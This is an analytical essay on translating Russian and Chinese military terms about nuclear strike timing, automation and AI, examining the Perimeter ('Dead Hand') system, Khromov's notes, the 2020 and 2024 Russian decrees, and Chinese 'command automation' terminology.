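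Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a report from the US research organisation CNA. They caution that many people who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand it, and they consulted CNA's AI specialists to judge the technical significance of various reports. Fink was a co-author, so this view is not wholly independent of her reading of Burenok, but it draws on a much wider range of Russian sources.

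Some Russian talk of AI in command refers to more than automation. The plans that CSIS describes include an "intelligent" component that would forecast how far and how fast troops will advance and what losses they will take, then suggest courses of action from which the commander would choose. Much of this remains undeveloped. Russian assessments put the language-processing technology the component needs at levels 1 to 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. Edmonds and colleagues found a prevalent view among Russian military thinkers that an operator should stay in the decision cycle, but they also found predictions that full autonomy is inevitable.

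These plans mainly concern assessment, where mistranslation does the most harm. If a translator translates *avtomatizatsiya* as "AI", the reader will think a machine judges the situation, when the original may describe one that passes messages. If *intellektualizatsiya* is translated as "automation", the reader will expect fixed rules that engineers can check in advance, and won't realize that the program's forecasts could change as it learns.

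## Russian names for nuclear strikes and the phrase "launch on warning"

Russian military writers have three names for a nuclear strike in reply to an attack. *Otvetnyi udar* means "answering strike", from *otvet*, "answer". *Vstrechnyi* comes from the word for a meeting and describes something coming from the opposite direction, such as oncoming traffic, so a *vstrechnyi udar* is a strike whose missiles pass the enemy's on the way. *Otvetno-vstrechnyi udar* joins the two adjectives into an "answering-meeting strike". English writers usually translate this last term as "launch on warning", a phrase that US reports also use to explain the Chinese posture *yujing fanji*.

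The Russian compound does not specify when missiles are launched. They could "meet" an attack while every enemy warhead is still in the air, or after a few have exploded and hundreds more are on their way. A translator who chooses the earlier moment also makes the leaders seem more dependent on sensors and computers.

### Khromov's notes

Gennady Khromov worked from the 1960s with the Military Industrial Commission, the body that coordinated Soviet arms production, and took part in many decisions about strategic weapons. He wrote comments by hand in a copy of the Russian edition of Pavel Podvig's reference book on the country's nuclear forces. In April 2019, twelve years after Khromov's death, Podvig published two of the comments on his website with his own translation.

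Khromov defined an *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar* as an *otvetnyi udar* under conditions of an attack. In this case, some warheads have already hit their targets, and the command uses those explosions to confirm that the attack is real before ordering the response. Under his other, stricter note, the leaders decide what to do and the forces prepare between the detection of the enemy's launch and the first impact, but the order to carry out the strike "can be issued only after first nuclear explosions" on the country's territory.

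| Russian term | Literal sense | Moment of launch, according to Khromov | Usual English | English that Khromov's notes support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *vstrechnyi udar* | Meeting strike | Before the first warhead lands | No settled translation | Launch on warning |
| *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar* | Answering-meeting strike | After the first explosions, while other warheads are arriving | Launch on warning | Launch under attack |
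| *otvetnyi udar* | Answering strike | After the attack | Retaliatory strike, counterstrike | Retaliation after absorbing an attack |

Khromov explained *vstrechnyi* only as "before the impact". Podvig matched it with launch on warning and concluded that the common use of *otvetno-vstrechnyi* for launch on warning was apparently incorrect. He said the correction also applied to his own book, because American discussion of these options had heavily influenced its terminology. One of its chapters, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, calls the main option in Soviet doctrine "the counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike". According to the chapter, a launch-on-warning counterstrike puts exceptionally high demands on the readiness of the forces and on the command system. Khromov wrote much the same about the *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, so the book and the notes probably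 describe one Soviet option under two English names.

In Khromov's account, Soviet planners preferred the plain *otvetnyi udar* to this option as their main plan, because its technical requirements were easier to meet and it gave the leaders more time. They kept both options to make an attacker less confident of success. Podvig dates the launch-under-attack option to the early 1980s, when designers hardened the R-36M2, a heavy silo-based missile, against nuclear effects. Its black coating apparently helped it to fly through a mushroom cloud, and Khromov recalled that the hardening programme cost as much as building hardened silos had a decade earlier. A force that always fired before the first impact would have had little reason to spend so much on this, but a hardened missile is also useful to a force that rides out the whole attack. The hardware is therefore consistent with Khromov's definition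 but does not prove it.

The notes are one man's recollection, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, also cites a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, for the expectation that explosions on Soviet soil would confirm an attack. Podvig adds that the system technically allowed a launch based on early warning alone, which seems slightly at odds with Khromov's "only". Khromov may have been describing the procedure that commanders were supposed to follow rather than a technical barrier to launching on warning alone. The technical barrier that Podvig's book describes is different: nobody could send the launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the warning system.

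### From a short warning to a machine that decides

A familiar argument about automation starts from the usual translation. If Russia plans to launch on warning, its leaders have to give the order before the first impact, which leaves them a few minutes at best. That seems too little time for people to make such a decision, so Russia must have given part of it to machines, or soon will.

Sokov (2020) gives a cautious version in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, a commentary published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. He reads a Russian decree of that year as referring to launch on warning. He argues that once hypersonic missiles are in service, warning time would be so short that leaders would have to act on the first signal without checking it. He compares this with the early 1980s, when American Pershing II missiles in West Germany left Soviet leaders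 to choose between launching on first warning and riding out the attack. The Soviet Union signed a treaty that removed the Pershings, and it also built Perimeter, which Sokov calls "semi-automated". He concludes that Russia might now automate the launch decision further.

Sokov bases the argument on the decree rather than the name of the strike, but leaves out the option that Khromov described. Soviet leaders could use the warning time to issue the preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one, and then wait for explosions. They did not have to choose between firing on the first signal and absorbing the whole attack, and nobody would have had to take an irreversible step before impact. Podvig adds that the response was not automatic even after an explosion. The leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single missile, or even a single detonation, if they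 thought it was an accident.

A shortage of time can also lead planners away from automation. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack. One reason, according to Podvig, was that American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos. Another was that the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders several minutes to decide. The satellites it developed later did not add much. Because time was so short, the designers moved the launch order to a later point and left people in charge of it.

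Waiting only makes sense if enough weapons survive, and specialists disagree about whether they would. Sokov considers the Russian arsenal too vulnerable to ride out an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, but calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. That would probably deter most attackers, unless they believed that missile defences could stop the few remaining missiles. Trenin, writing for the Carnegie Moscow Center in 2020, says Russian strategists hold on to launch on warning because of American missile defence and possible weapons in space. He also reports that many Russian experts consider it too risky and would rather wait for explosions.

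Even if the usual translation is right and Russia does plan to fire before impact, it does not follow that a machine decides to launch. By Lewis's estimate, an American president would have just as little time, yet the United States has kept the decision with the president. A tight deadline is a strong reason to automate detection, assessment and transmission, but the claim that software also makes the decision needs its own evidence.

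The translation also affects how people describe past false alarms. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway. The Federation of American Scientists, which describes the command system as "built on the principle of launch-on-warning", says the Russians realised their mistake perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a launch decision. Podvig doubts that anyone activated the leaders' nuclear terminals that day. Even if someone had, he argues, the standard procedure would have allowed the leaders to issue at most the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

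He makes a similar point about September 1983, when a satellite warning program reported several American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The alarm appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, so the machine did play a part in the assessment. But a false alarm produces no explosions, so if Khromov was right about the procedure, the Soviet command would have waited for confirmation and not received it.

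### Russian speakers who mean launch on warning

The best evidence for the usual translation comes from Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile force. Saradzhyan (2018), in *Putin’s Remarks on Use of Nuclear Weapons Are Confusing*, cites a 2011 interview in which Karakayev explained that Russia would carry out an *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar* after detecting a mass launch but before the warheads landed, and would begin an *otvetnyi udar* only after they had landed. Khromov gives the same timing for the *vstrechnyi* as Karakayev does for the *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*. Saradzhyan adds that Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, has made clear that Russia kept planning for *otvetno-vstrechnyi* strikes after the Soviet collapse. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2015), Dvorkin, another Russian specialist, lists a "launch-on-warning strike" among the leadership's options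 and says the decision can come before enemy missiles hit.

Khromov knew Soviet planning firsthand, while Karakayev was talking about the force he commanded in 2011. The meaning may have shifted in between, or weapons planners and missile officers may never have used the term in the same way. Either way, no single English phrase suits every text. A translator has good reason to consider "launch under attack" for a Soviet planning document from the 1980s, but should use "launch on warning" for Karakayev, even if Khromov would have objected to how Karakayev used the Russian term.

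President Vladimir Putin used the term at the Valdai forum in October 2018, and English-language sources have translated it in at least three ways. Kremlin.ru's *Meeting of the Valdai International Discussion Club* (2018) uses "reciprocal counter strike", a phrase few readers would recognise. Radio Farda's *Putin Says Russia Rules Out Launching Preemptive Nuclear Strikes* uses "launch under attack", and Saradzhyan prefers "counter-strike on warning".

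Putin's explanation is clearer than any of these names. He described a warning system that detects a launch, tracks the missile and works out where the warhead will fall. Russia would strike only when it knew for certain that it was under attack, which "takes a few seconds to understand", and its missiles would fly out against the incoming ones. He mentioned no explosions, so this is launch on warning. Radio Farda's "launch under attack" is right only in the looser American sense, since the same report describes Russia responding once its warning systems spot incoming missiles. The Associated Press' *Putin says Russia would only use its nuclear weapons in retaliation* (2018) avoided the problem by giving the condition for a strike without naming the type of strike.

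Putin had given a similar explanation in a documentary that March, so the remark was not a slip. At Valdai in 2023, he said that a counter-attack would follow from the moment a launch was detected, according to TASS's *Russia’s retaliatory nuclear strike to leave enemy with no chances of survival*.

The phrase "few seconds" is the part of Putin's 2018 remarks most relevant to machines. Only software could identify an attack that fast, so he was describing an automated assessment, or at least a very optimistic idea of one. He did not say that software would then order the strike. He was also speaking to an international audience that he wanted to deter, and in 2019 Podvig advised treating the remarks with some skepticism.

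"Counterstrike" is a poor translation because it can stand for either half of the Russian compound *otvetno-vstrechnyi*, and so does not show when the missiles are launched. The Kremlin's "counter" almost certainly translates *vstrechnyi*, since Putin explains it by describing missiles flying in opposite directions. Saradzhyan, however, uses "counterstrike" on its own for *otvetnyi*.

*Otvetnyi* can be just as loose in Russian. The Russian version of *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig 2006) translates "launch on warning" literally, as *zapusk po preduprezhdeniyu*, then explains it as launching forces in an *otvetnyi udar* before the attack destroys its targets. The adjective there means "retaliatory" and does not imply that anyone has waited for an explosion. The article also treats launch on warning as an option that both superpowers had found worth the risk, but Podvig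 later revised this view of Soviet practice.

### The decrees of 2020 and 2024

Russia's published nuclear policy does not use any of the three names. The decree of June 2020 lists circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. In CNA's informal translation, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), the first is "the receipt of reliable information about the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* notes that formal policy had not included this scenario before. A decree of November 2024 replaced the earlier one and kept the condition. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024) prints the new text in Russian and English.

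Commentators have added the name "launch on warning". The Strategist's *Russia's new strategy for nuclear war* puts "(i.e. a launch on warning)" after the 2020 condition, where a reader could mistake it for part of the decree. Trenin writes that the document "names launch on warning as the basic response to nuclear attack", although the document neither uses that name nor ranks the conditions. Sokov introduces the list as the conditions in which Russia "will (almost) definitely" use nuclear weapons. But the Russian in the 2024 text is *usloviya, opredelyayushchie vozmozhnost'*, "conditions determining the possibility", and CNA's version of the 2020 decree likewise has conditions that "make it possible". Both decrees leave the decision to the president in a separate paragraph. He may therefore decide to fire when he receives information about a launch, but he is not obliged to, and neither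 text specifies when the missiles should be launched.

Still, the wording is good evidence that Russia reserves the option to launch on warning. Both decrees list an enemy's actual use of nuclear weapons separately from the condition about launches. If Russia always meant to wait for explosions, the condition about use would cover nearly every case and the one about launches would add little. Because the list concerns the use of nuclear weapons, it is harder to defend Khromov's reading by saying that news of a launch only marks the point at which the leaders start preparing.

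The 2024 decree also shows that its drafters could set a later trigger when they wanted one. A new condition covers a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic craft, and it requires reliable information that they have taken off and crossed the Russian border. The condition for ballistic missiles does not require a border crossing.

Neither decree defines "reliable" information, which is the most important gap concerning the role of machines. The Russian adjective, *dostovernyi*, describes information that people can trust as true. A computer's rating might be enough, or the leaders might want radar to confirm what the satellites detected, or an officer to vouch for both the radar and satellite data. Sokov raises the same question, given the false alarms of 1983 and 1995. A translator cannot answer it, and should avoid "confirmed", which would suggest that someone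 had checked the information.

*Otvetnyi* does appear in the 2024 text, in a condition about attacks that would disrupt the nuclear forces' *otvetnye deistviya*. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute translates this as "response actions", while CNA has "retaliatory actions" in the equivalent passage from 2020. Both translations are fair. The phrase covers a response at any time, so the adjective does not have Karakayev's narrow sense here, and the passage does not imply that Russia plans to fire only after warheads have landed.

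Podvig's view of current practice shifted slightly as these texts appeared. In 2019 his short answer to whether Russia had a launch-on-warning option was "we don't really know". Putin's remarks suggested that it did, but Podvig thought that, despite Russia's investment in early warning, its geography still prevented the system from giving leaders enough time. By 2025 he accepted that the decrees clearly indicate the possibility of a launch based on warning data alone. He adds that the purpose may be to keep an attacker guessing, and that the wording does not make launch on warning the preferred option or the only one.

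He suspects that the basic procedure is still the Soviet one, because the reasons for it have not changed, though he allows that some details may differ. He infers this from geography and the survivability of the forces, and outsiders have no current Russian orders to check it against. They do not know whether today's commanders would wait for an explosion, or exactly who has to join the call on which the leaders agree a response. "Russia reserves the right to launch on warning" is a fair English summary of the decrees, but they do not establish that Russia has a launch-on-warning posture, which is a claim about how its forces operate.

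## The Perimeter system and its description as an automatic launcher

Perimeter (*Perimetr* in Russian) is usually the system English-language writers mean when they claim that a Russian machine could start a nuclear strike. The Soviet military built it to get a launch order to the missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Its nickname, "Dead Hand", comes from the Russian *myortvaya ruka*. News reports tend to call the system automatic, which fits the end of the process, when rockets broadcast the order and missiles can fire without their crews, but is much harder to justify for the decision to send the order.

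### How an order would reach the missiles

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), published in the New York Times, was an early and influential account of the system. Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the chapter in Podvig's reference book, is more cautious about automation, but it is not independent of Blair's work. It relies mostly on a later book by him, with additions from Yarynich, the former missile officer, and others.

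A person, the supreme commander, starts the process by issuing the preliminary command in a crisis or after a warning of attack. This connects the links of the command network so that it can carry a launch order and its codes. If the forces are already on high alert, he can issue the command before the early-warning system has detected anything. At about the same time he may authorise the central command centre, or a reserve one, to retaliate if it loses contact with him. Blair describes this advance permission as a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff to a radio station, probably in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise withholds so that lower ranks cannot launch on their own.

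Equipment then checks whether nuclear weapons have exploded and whether contact with the leadership has broken off. If both have happened, an order goes to rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order to the nuclear missiles.

| Step | Person or machine | Blair | *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* |
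|---|---|---|---|
| Giving permission in advance | Person | The General Staff | The supreme commander |
| Detecting explosions | Machine | Near the radio station | On national territory |
| Detecting lost contact | Machine | With the General Staff | With the supreme commander |
| Ordering the launch | Disputed | Equipment forms the order, and a small team carries out "mechanical procedures" | People at the central or a reserve command centre |
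| Broadcasting the order | Machine | Rockets, during a 30-minute flight | Rockets, for 20 to 50 minutes |
| Firing the nuclear missiles | Machine | Silo and mobile missiles, without local crews | Silo missiles, without regimental crews |

The difference over lost contact affects who is still alive to decide. If only the supreme commander has gone silent, generals at the central command centre can still weigh the evidence, and they have their own launch codes. If the General Staff has gone silent too, the decision falls to whoever is in the radio bunker. The two accounts may describe successive fallbacks rather than contradict each other. The chapter applies the conditions for retaliation to the whole command network and describes Perimeter as one reserve channel within it. English retellings usually apply the conditions to Perimeter itself, which makes it sound as if the channel decides whether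 to retaliate.

Blair's best physical evidence is an exercise on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. By his reconstruction, the General Staff sent the "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The radio station then passed a launch order to an SS-20 rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and headed for a test area in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the rockets could transmit an order and that a missile could act on it, but weak evidence of an automatic decision, since the General Staff began the exercise and Blair does not describe what the small team did that day.

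The rockets also have several English names. Blair calls them "communications rockets", the chapter uses "command rockets", and other writers prefer "command missiles" or "signal rockets". The usual Russian term is *komandnye rakety*, and *raketa* means both "rocket" and "missile". "Command rocket" is the safest choice, because "command missile" suggests a weapon and "signal rocket" suggests a flare.

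### The automatic design that Soviet officials considered

Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter in which no person would order the launch. Under this original plan, according to the chapter, a leader could activate Perimeter after the first signs of an attack. If the system's command post received no order to stop within a set time, the command rockets would take off by themselves. The leader could still cancel the process if the warning proved false, and his death would not prevent retaliation. The planners rejected this version because they might be unable to stop the process once it started. By all indications, according to the chapter, the Soviet Union never deployed it.

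Some of the men involved disagreed about whether the system was automatic. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons designers. One of them, Varfolomei Korobushin, had been responsible for the missile force's control systems. In December 1992 he said that a system called *myortvaya ruka* was in place and would automatically launch every surviving missile, even if an attack had destroyed all the leaders and command centres. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, with "no need for anyone to push a button".

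Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed that trigger. His institute's director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, apparently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so it "was never realized". Surikov added that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin.

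Korobushin told the Americans that the automatic trigger existed, but according to Surikov, who designed it, Korobushin had persuaded Akhromeev to reject it. Korobushin had a reason to exaggerate. He brought up the system when the interviewer asked about an American directive on nuclear targeting, which he said "would have been futile". Surikov had less reason to invent his account, since it described the failure of his own project, and a designer would normally learn whether his design had been built. Andrian Danilevich, a general who advised the General Staff on doctrine, also said that the Soviets had thought such systems too dangerous and unreliable, and had stopped developing them.

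It is not settled, however, whether the automatic trigger was deployed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several interviewees said it was, to be activated only in a crisis. They also cite a book by the weapons historian Steven Zaloga and a later article by Blair for the view that it became operational. It seems more likely that the trigger was rejected, but the testimony on both sides relies on a few elderly men's memories of a very secret project.

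Part of the disagreement may be about the name. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser who took part in Korobushin's interview, explained in a later interview that the command rockets had two triggers. The central command could order their launch, or "Dead Hand" could launch them once a leader had unblocked it and the sensors had registered an attack. In this usage, Perimeter's rockets could be on duty whether or not anyone had installed Dead Hand. An English reader who takes both names to mean the whole system would therefore mistake a witness's confirmation that the rockets existed for confirmation of the automatic trigger.

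Korobushin spoke Russian in the interviews, and one of the researchers prepared the English record from notes. "Automatically" is therefore the researcher's word, and the notes may not preserve the adverb Korobushin used. His remark about the button is better evidence, because a note-taker could hardly have produced it by confusing *avtomaticheskii* with *avtomatizirovannyi*.

Even in Korobushin's version, people have a role. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, he replied that it was not switched on. Someone would have to activate it in a crisis, knowing what it might do. "Automatic once activated" would be a fair description of the system he described.

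### How Perimeter became "Dead Hand" in English

Blair does not use the name Perimeter in his 1993 article. He uses "dead hand" as a metaphor, in a sentence about "the dead hand of the Soviet leadership" setting off a counterstrike. His wording is inconsistent about how automatic the system was. He writes that it could launch thousands of warheads "automatically", then that a small team must be present, and then that the rest of the apparatus is "totally automated". A careful reader could work out that the system was not fully automatic, but only by noticing the clause about the team.

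News coverage used the metaphor as a name. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1993), begins, "The Russians call it the 'dead hand'". If Blair was right, the report continued, this was the first known time that "a machine has been readied to press the button". Korobushin had already used the name in an interview ten months earlier, but he meant the automatic trigger.

In the same report, some American intelligence officials said the available evidence did not support Blair's claim. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, said his instinct was that the Russians "wouldn't do that", though he had seen enough surprises not to rule it out. But Stephen Meyer, a specialist on the Russian military at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the account "quite credible" and said many of the pieces had been known for some time. They disagreed about whether the system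 existed and gave much less attention to what the small team did.

Press accounts soon left out the team. The Independent described a machine that could retaliate after an attack had killed Russia's leaders, and warned that no human could reverse a mistake by its sensors. The American magazine Reason went further in its *Defense* column, calling the system "a doomsday machine capable of automatically launching nuclear missiles" and describing command passing from humans to "mechanical devices". Blair, however, had used "mechanical" for procedures that people carried out.

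By 2007 "automated" had replaced "automatic", but with the same meaning. Slate asked that year whether a terrorist bomb in Russia could trigger "an antiquated automated dead-hand system". The question makes sense only if the system had no staff, or none who could affect what it did.

Two works published in 2009 brought Perimeter to a much larger audience. One was *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race by the journalist David Hoffman. When he discussed it with Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman explained that "Dead Hand" was the plan for a completely automated system, which the Soviets dropped because they thought it too risky to trust computers with the decision. They built Perimeter instead, with men in a bunker as a "human firewall". The book is therefore named after the rejected design, though few people would have known this from the cover alone.

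Nicholas Thompson's article in Wired magazine treated "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" as synonyms. The copy that circulated on a mailing list as Infowarrior's *Soviet Doomsday Machine* gives the technical name as Perimeter, "but some called it Mertvaya Ruka, or Dead Hand". Thompson noted that Yarynich and Blair had been writing about the system since 1993 without making much impression on the public. His version spread quickly. Within days, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) repeated that Perimeter was "also known as" Dead Hand. The opening sentence of ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) described "a device that triggers a nuclear holocaust" and mentioned no people.

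Both headlines allude to *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a Soviet doomsday machine fires by itself and nobody can turn it off. Soviet planners, however, rejected the automatic version of Perimeter because they feared that outcome.

The merger has persisted in English-language sources. The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020) gives both names for a system that would "automatically trigger" missile launches, and links to Thompson's article. English Wikipedia has its article under "Dead Hand" and has called the system "automatic or semi-automatic", which leaves the question open. Decoding Curiosity's *The Dead Hand System* (2026), published on a personal blog, has a subtitle about the "Perimeter Automatic Nuclear Command and Control System". The blog is not an authority on Soviet engineering, but the title and subtitle are fairly representative of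 what English readers now find.

### Fox News and Samuel Bendett

In 2024 Fox News reported on a paper by Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology. The article quotes Bendett, who writes that Perimeter's survival implies a Russian preference for "semiautomatic, instead of fully automated, systems". But earlier the article calls Perimeter "an automatic nuclear weapons control system from the Cold War", and a reader who stopped there would take the system as a precedent for letting machines decide.

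The order of the article's sentences also makes Perimeter sound like an AI system. The article first reports Bendett's view that artificial intelligence could help if the political leaders were incapacitated, and continues, "The system, called Perimeter". The accounts by Blair, Korobushin and Surikov describe sensors, radio links and rules that engineers fixed in advance, and nothing in them involves AI.

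Fox News also writes that Russia's military ultimately wants AI in decisions about "when and how to deploy nuclear weapons". Bendett put it more mildly, telling the network that officials describe AI as a tool for data analysis and decision-making, and that nuclear forces would be part of a wider effort to use it "alongside analysis and understanding done by human operators". The Fox News summary leaves out the human operators, just as the small team in Blair's 1993 account was left out when it was summarized.

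Bendett does not cite a Russian official who said that semi-automatic systems are better. He infers the preference from the fact that Perimeter still exists, but a government may keep an old system because replacing it would be expensive. If Surikov's account is right, the Soviet leadership's rejection of an automatic design in the 1980s is stronger but older evidence, because the leadership had a choice.

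His adjectives are hard to translate back into Russian, too. By "fully automated" he means what a Russian engineer would call *avtomaticheskii*, and by "semiautomatic" probably *avtomatizirovannyi*. A word-for-word translation would contrast "half-automatic" with "completely automated". It would be clearer to write that people still have to order the launch.

### Medvedev's "dead hand"

In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was then deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, used the nickname in a quarrel with Donald Trump. In a Telegram post, he told Trump to remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "dead hand" could be. He described it in Russian as *ne sushchestvuyushchaya v prirode*, "not existing in nature", which some English reports shortened to "the fabled 'Dead Hand'".

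"Fabled" is a clever choice, but it can mean "famous" as well as "imaginary", and many readers will have understood only the first. The Russian is an ironic denial. Medvedev mentions the system, says it does not exist, and expects his audience to draw its own conclusion. He did not use the name Perimeter or explain who or what would order a launch. His post is not evidence that Russia has an automatic launcher, though it is good evidence that he wanted to sound threatening.

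### How much choice the crew would have

Correcting "automatic" to "semi-automatic" can reassure readers too much. Hoffman and Blair could be describing the same officers, but Hoffman's "human firewall" suggests that they might refuse to launch, while Blair's "mechanical procedures" suggests that they carry out steps on a checklist.

The crew would have little room for judgement. Their leaders would already have given permission, the instruments would show nuclear explosions, and nobody in Moscow would answer. The crew might have no other way to find out what had happened. The military also has a strong reason to choose and train people who will carry out the procedure, since a crew that hesitated would defeat the purpose of the system. A person may therefore press the button but contribute almost nothing to the decision.

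The verbs in the English accounts leave it unclear whether the crew had orders to launch. Hoffman says that the men in the bunker were "empowered" to launch if the conditions were met, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a command centre that "can" launch. Russian often uses a single verb, *mozhet*, for being able to do something and being allowed to do it, and neither meaning implies or rules out an order. If the crew did have orders to launch, the "firewall" would depend on somebody being willing to disobey them.

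Blair wrote that American commanders had long held authority to order retaliation under similar conditions, when they had lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions at home. Few people would call that arrangement automatic, because a senior commander presumably uses some judgement. A junior crew with a checklist would fall somewhere between that commander and Surikov's trigger. The rank of the people in the bunker and the information they have may matter more than whether the system is called automatic or automated.

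Even a crew with little choice makes a difference, because no order goes out if they do nothing, whereas under the rejected plan doing nothing would have allowed the launch to go ahead. A crew might also notice something the designers had not foreseen, such as an accident that damaged a communication line and disturbed the sensors on the same day. Korobushin's answer about earthquakes did not mention anybody checking the readings. He relied on the system being off in peacetime, but leaders would remove that safeguard by switching the system on in a crisis. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch could not be known but would clearly increase at such a time.

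Stefanovich, the researcher who worries about officers relying solely on a machine's conclusions, describes autonomous launch orders from Perimeter as "a theoretical possibility" and says a human always remains part of the chain. He prefers to see the system and its rockets as one more circuit for commanding the nuclear forces, which is close to the chapter's view of it as a reserve channel. But he also considers a fully automated retaliatory strike technologically feasible. If strategic stability deteriorated quickly, he writes, giving "machines" advance authority "may well return to the agenda".

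The English version of his article uses "and" where a reader would expect "but", between the theoretical possibility of automatic launch and the statement that a human always remains. The Russian text might show whether he thinks automatic launch is merely imaginable or a real option that Russia has so far declined. The word "return" is easier to interpret, because it fits the Soviet plan that Akhromeev and his colleagues seem to have rejected.

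The main obstacle was probably the concern that people might be unable to stop an automatic launch, rather than the difficulty of building the system. By 1984 the Soviet Union had rockets that could broadcast a launch order and missiles that could launch on receiving it, and Surikov had a design for the sensors. If a future Russian government became less worried about losing control, or more worried about a surprise attack, engineers might only have to connect the sensors to the command rockets.

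## Chinese words for automation, informatization and intelligentization

English-language claims about machines in Russian nuclear command usually concern one system, Perimeter. Similar claims about China more often start from general military terms, especially *zidonghua* (automation), *xinxihua* (informatization) and *zhinenghua* (intelligentization), which came into use in that order.

All three Chinese words end in *-hua*, which means "change" and works much like the English "-ize" or "-ization". Added to the word for "green", it gives *lühua*, the planting of trees and grass in a city; added to "modern", it gives *xiandaihua*, "modernization". In official Chinese, such a word often names a policy goal as well as a process, so the suffix doesn't show how much progress has been made. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues,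 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, quotes Xi Jinping's 2020 summary of how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should modernise: "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization".

The same Chinese form can modify a noun, as in *zhinenghua zhanzheng*, where *zhanzheng* means "war". Translators often write "intelligentized warfare", but the "-ed" makes the change sound complete. "Warfare that increasingly uses AI" would often be closer.

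### "Command automation"

*Zidong* literally means "self-moving" and is the everyday word for "automatic", as in an automatic door. *Zidonghua* means "automation" or, before a noun, "automated". The pair resembles the Russian *avtomaticheskii* and *avtomatizirovannyi*, but a Chinese author can use *zidonghua* both for a network with many staff and for a production line that runs with almost nobody present.

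The PLA combined *zidonghua*, "automation", with *zhihui*, "to command", in the term *zhihui zidonghua*. The literal translation, "command automation", suggests that machines give the orders in place of the commander. But the Chinese puts the two words side by side, so it can equally mean automating the messages, reports and map work that accompany a commander's decisions. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, describes the term as comparable to "C3", the American abbreviation for command, control and communications.

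The history of the missile force supports her gloss. Kania traces command automation to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai decided to set up a pilot project in the Second Artillery, which operated China's land-based missiles and became the Rocket Force in 2016. According to Cunningham, its engineers first had to overcome unreliable computers and work out how to enter Chinese text. During a test launch in October 1985, the force tried out a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters, using it to transmit the commander's spoken instructions to the people carrying them out. The machine automated the delivery of the order, and the force later used these computers as the nodes of its network.

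After the 1991 Gulf War, the Second Artillery began to combine command and communications with intelligence and electronic warfare in later versions of the system. By about 1998 it had installed the system in all its units. The system supplied distant commanders with maps and weather data to support their decisions. A 2004 textbook for missile officers, which Cunningham cites, also provides for a manual backup, in which liaison officers deliver orders in person if a unit's communications fail.

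### From "automation" to "information"

The term "command automation" gradually gave way to *zhihui xinxi xitong*, "command information system". The best evidence that both terms refer to the same kind of system is a 2012 encyclopedia of the missile force, which Cunningham quotes. Its entry for C3I (C3 plus intelligence) gives "military command automation system" and "military command information system" as alternative names. The entry lists personnel, equipment and software among the system's components. The Russian state standard similarly includes people in its definition of an automated system.

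The PLA's official glossary from about the same time uses the newer name for the Second Artillery's own system, and defines the system as a means for each level of command to direct the units below it. Neither Cunningham nor Kania dates the change. Kania mentions regulations, apparently from the early 2000s, that still had "command automation" in their titles, and she uses "command information systems" for what the PLA built afterwards.

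A reader who doesn't know this history may take "command automation" in a text from the 1990s as evidence that China had already handed launch decisions to computers. The same reader might notice that the phrase later became rarer and conclude that the PLA had retreated from automation, although the newer systems almost certainly automate more than the old ones did. "Computerised command network" would be a safer translation of both names.

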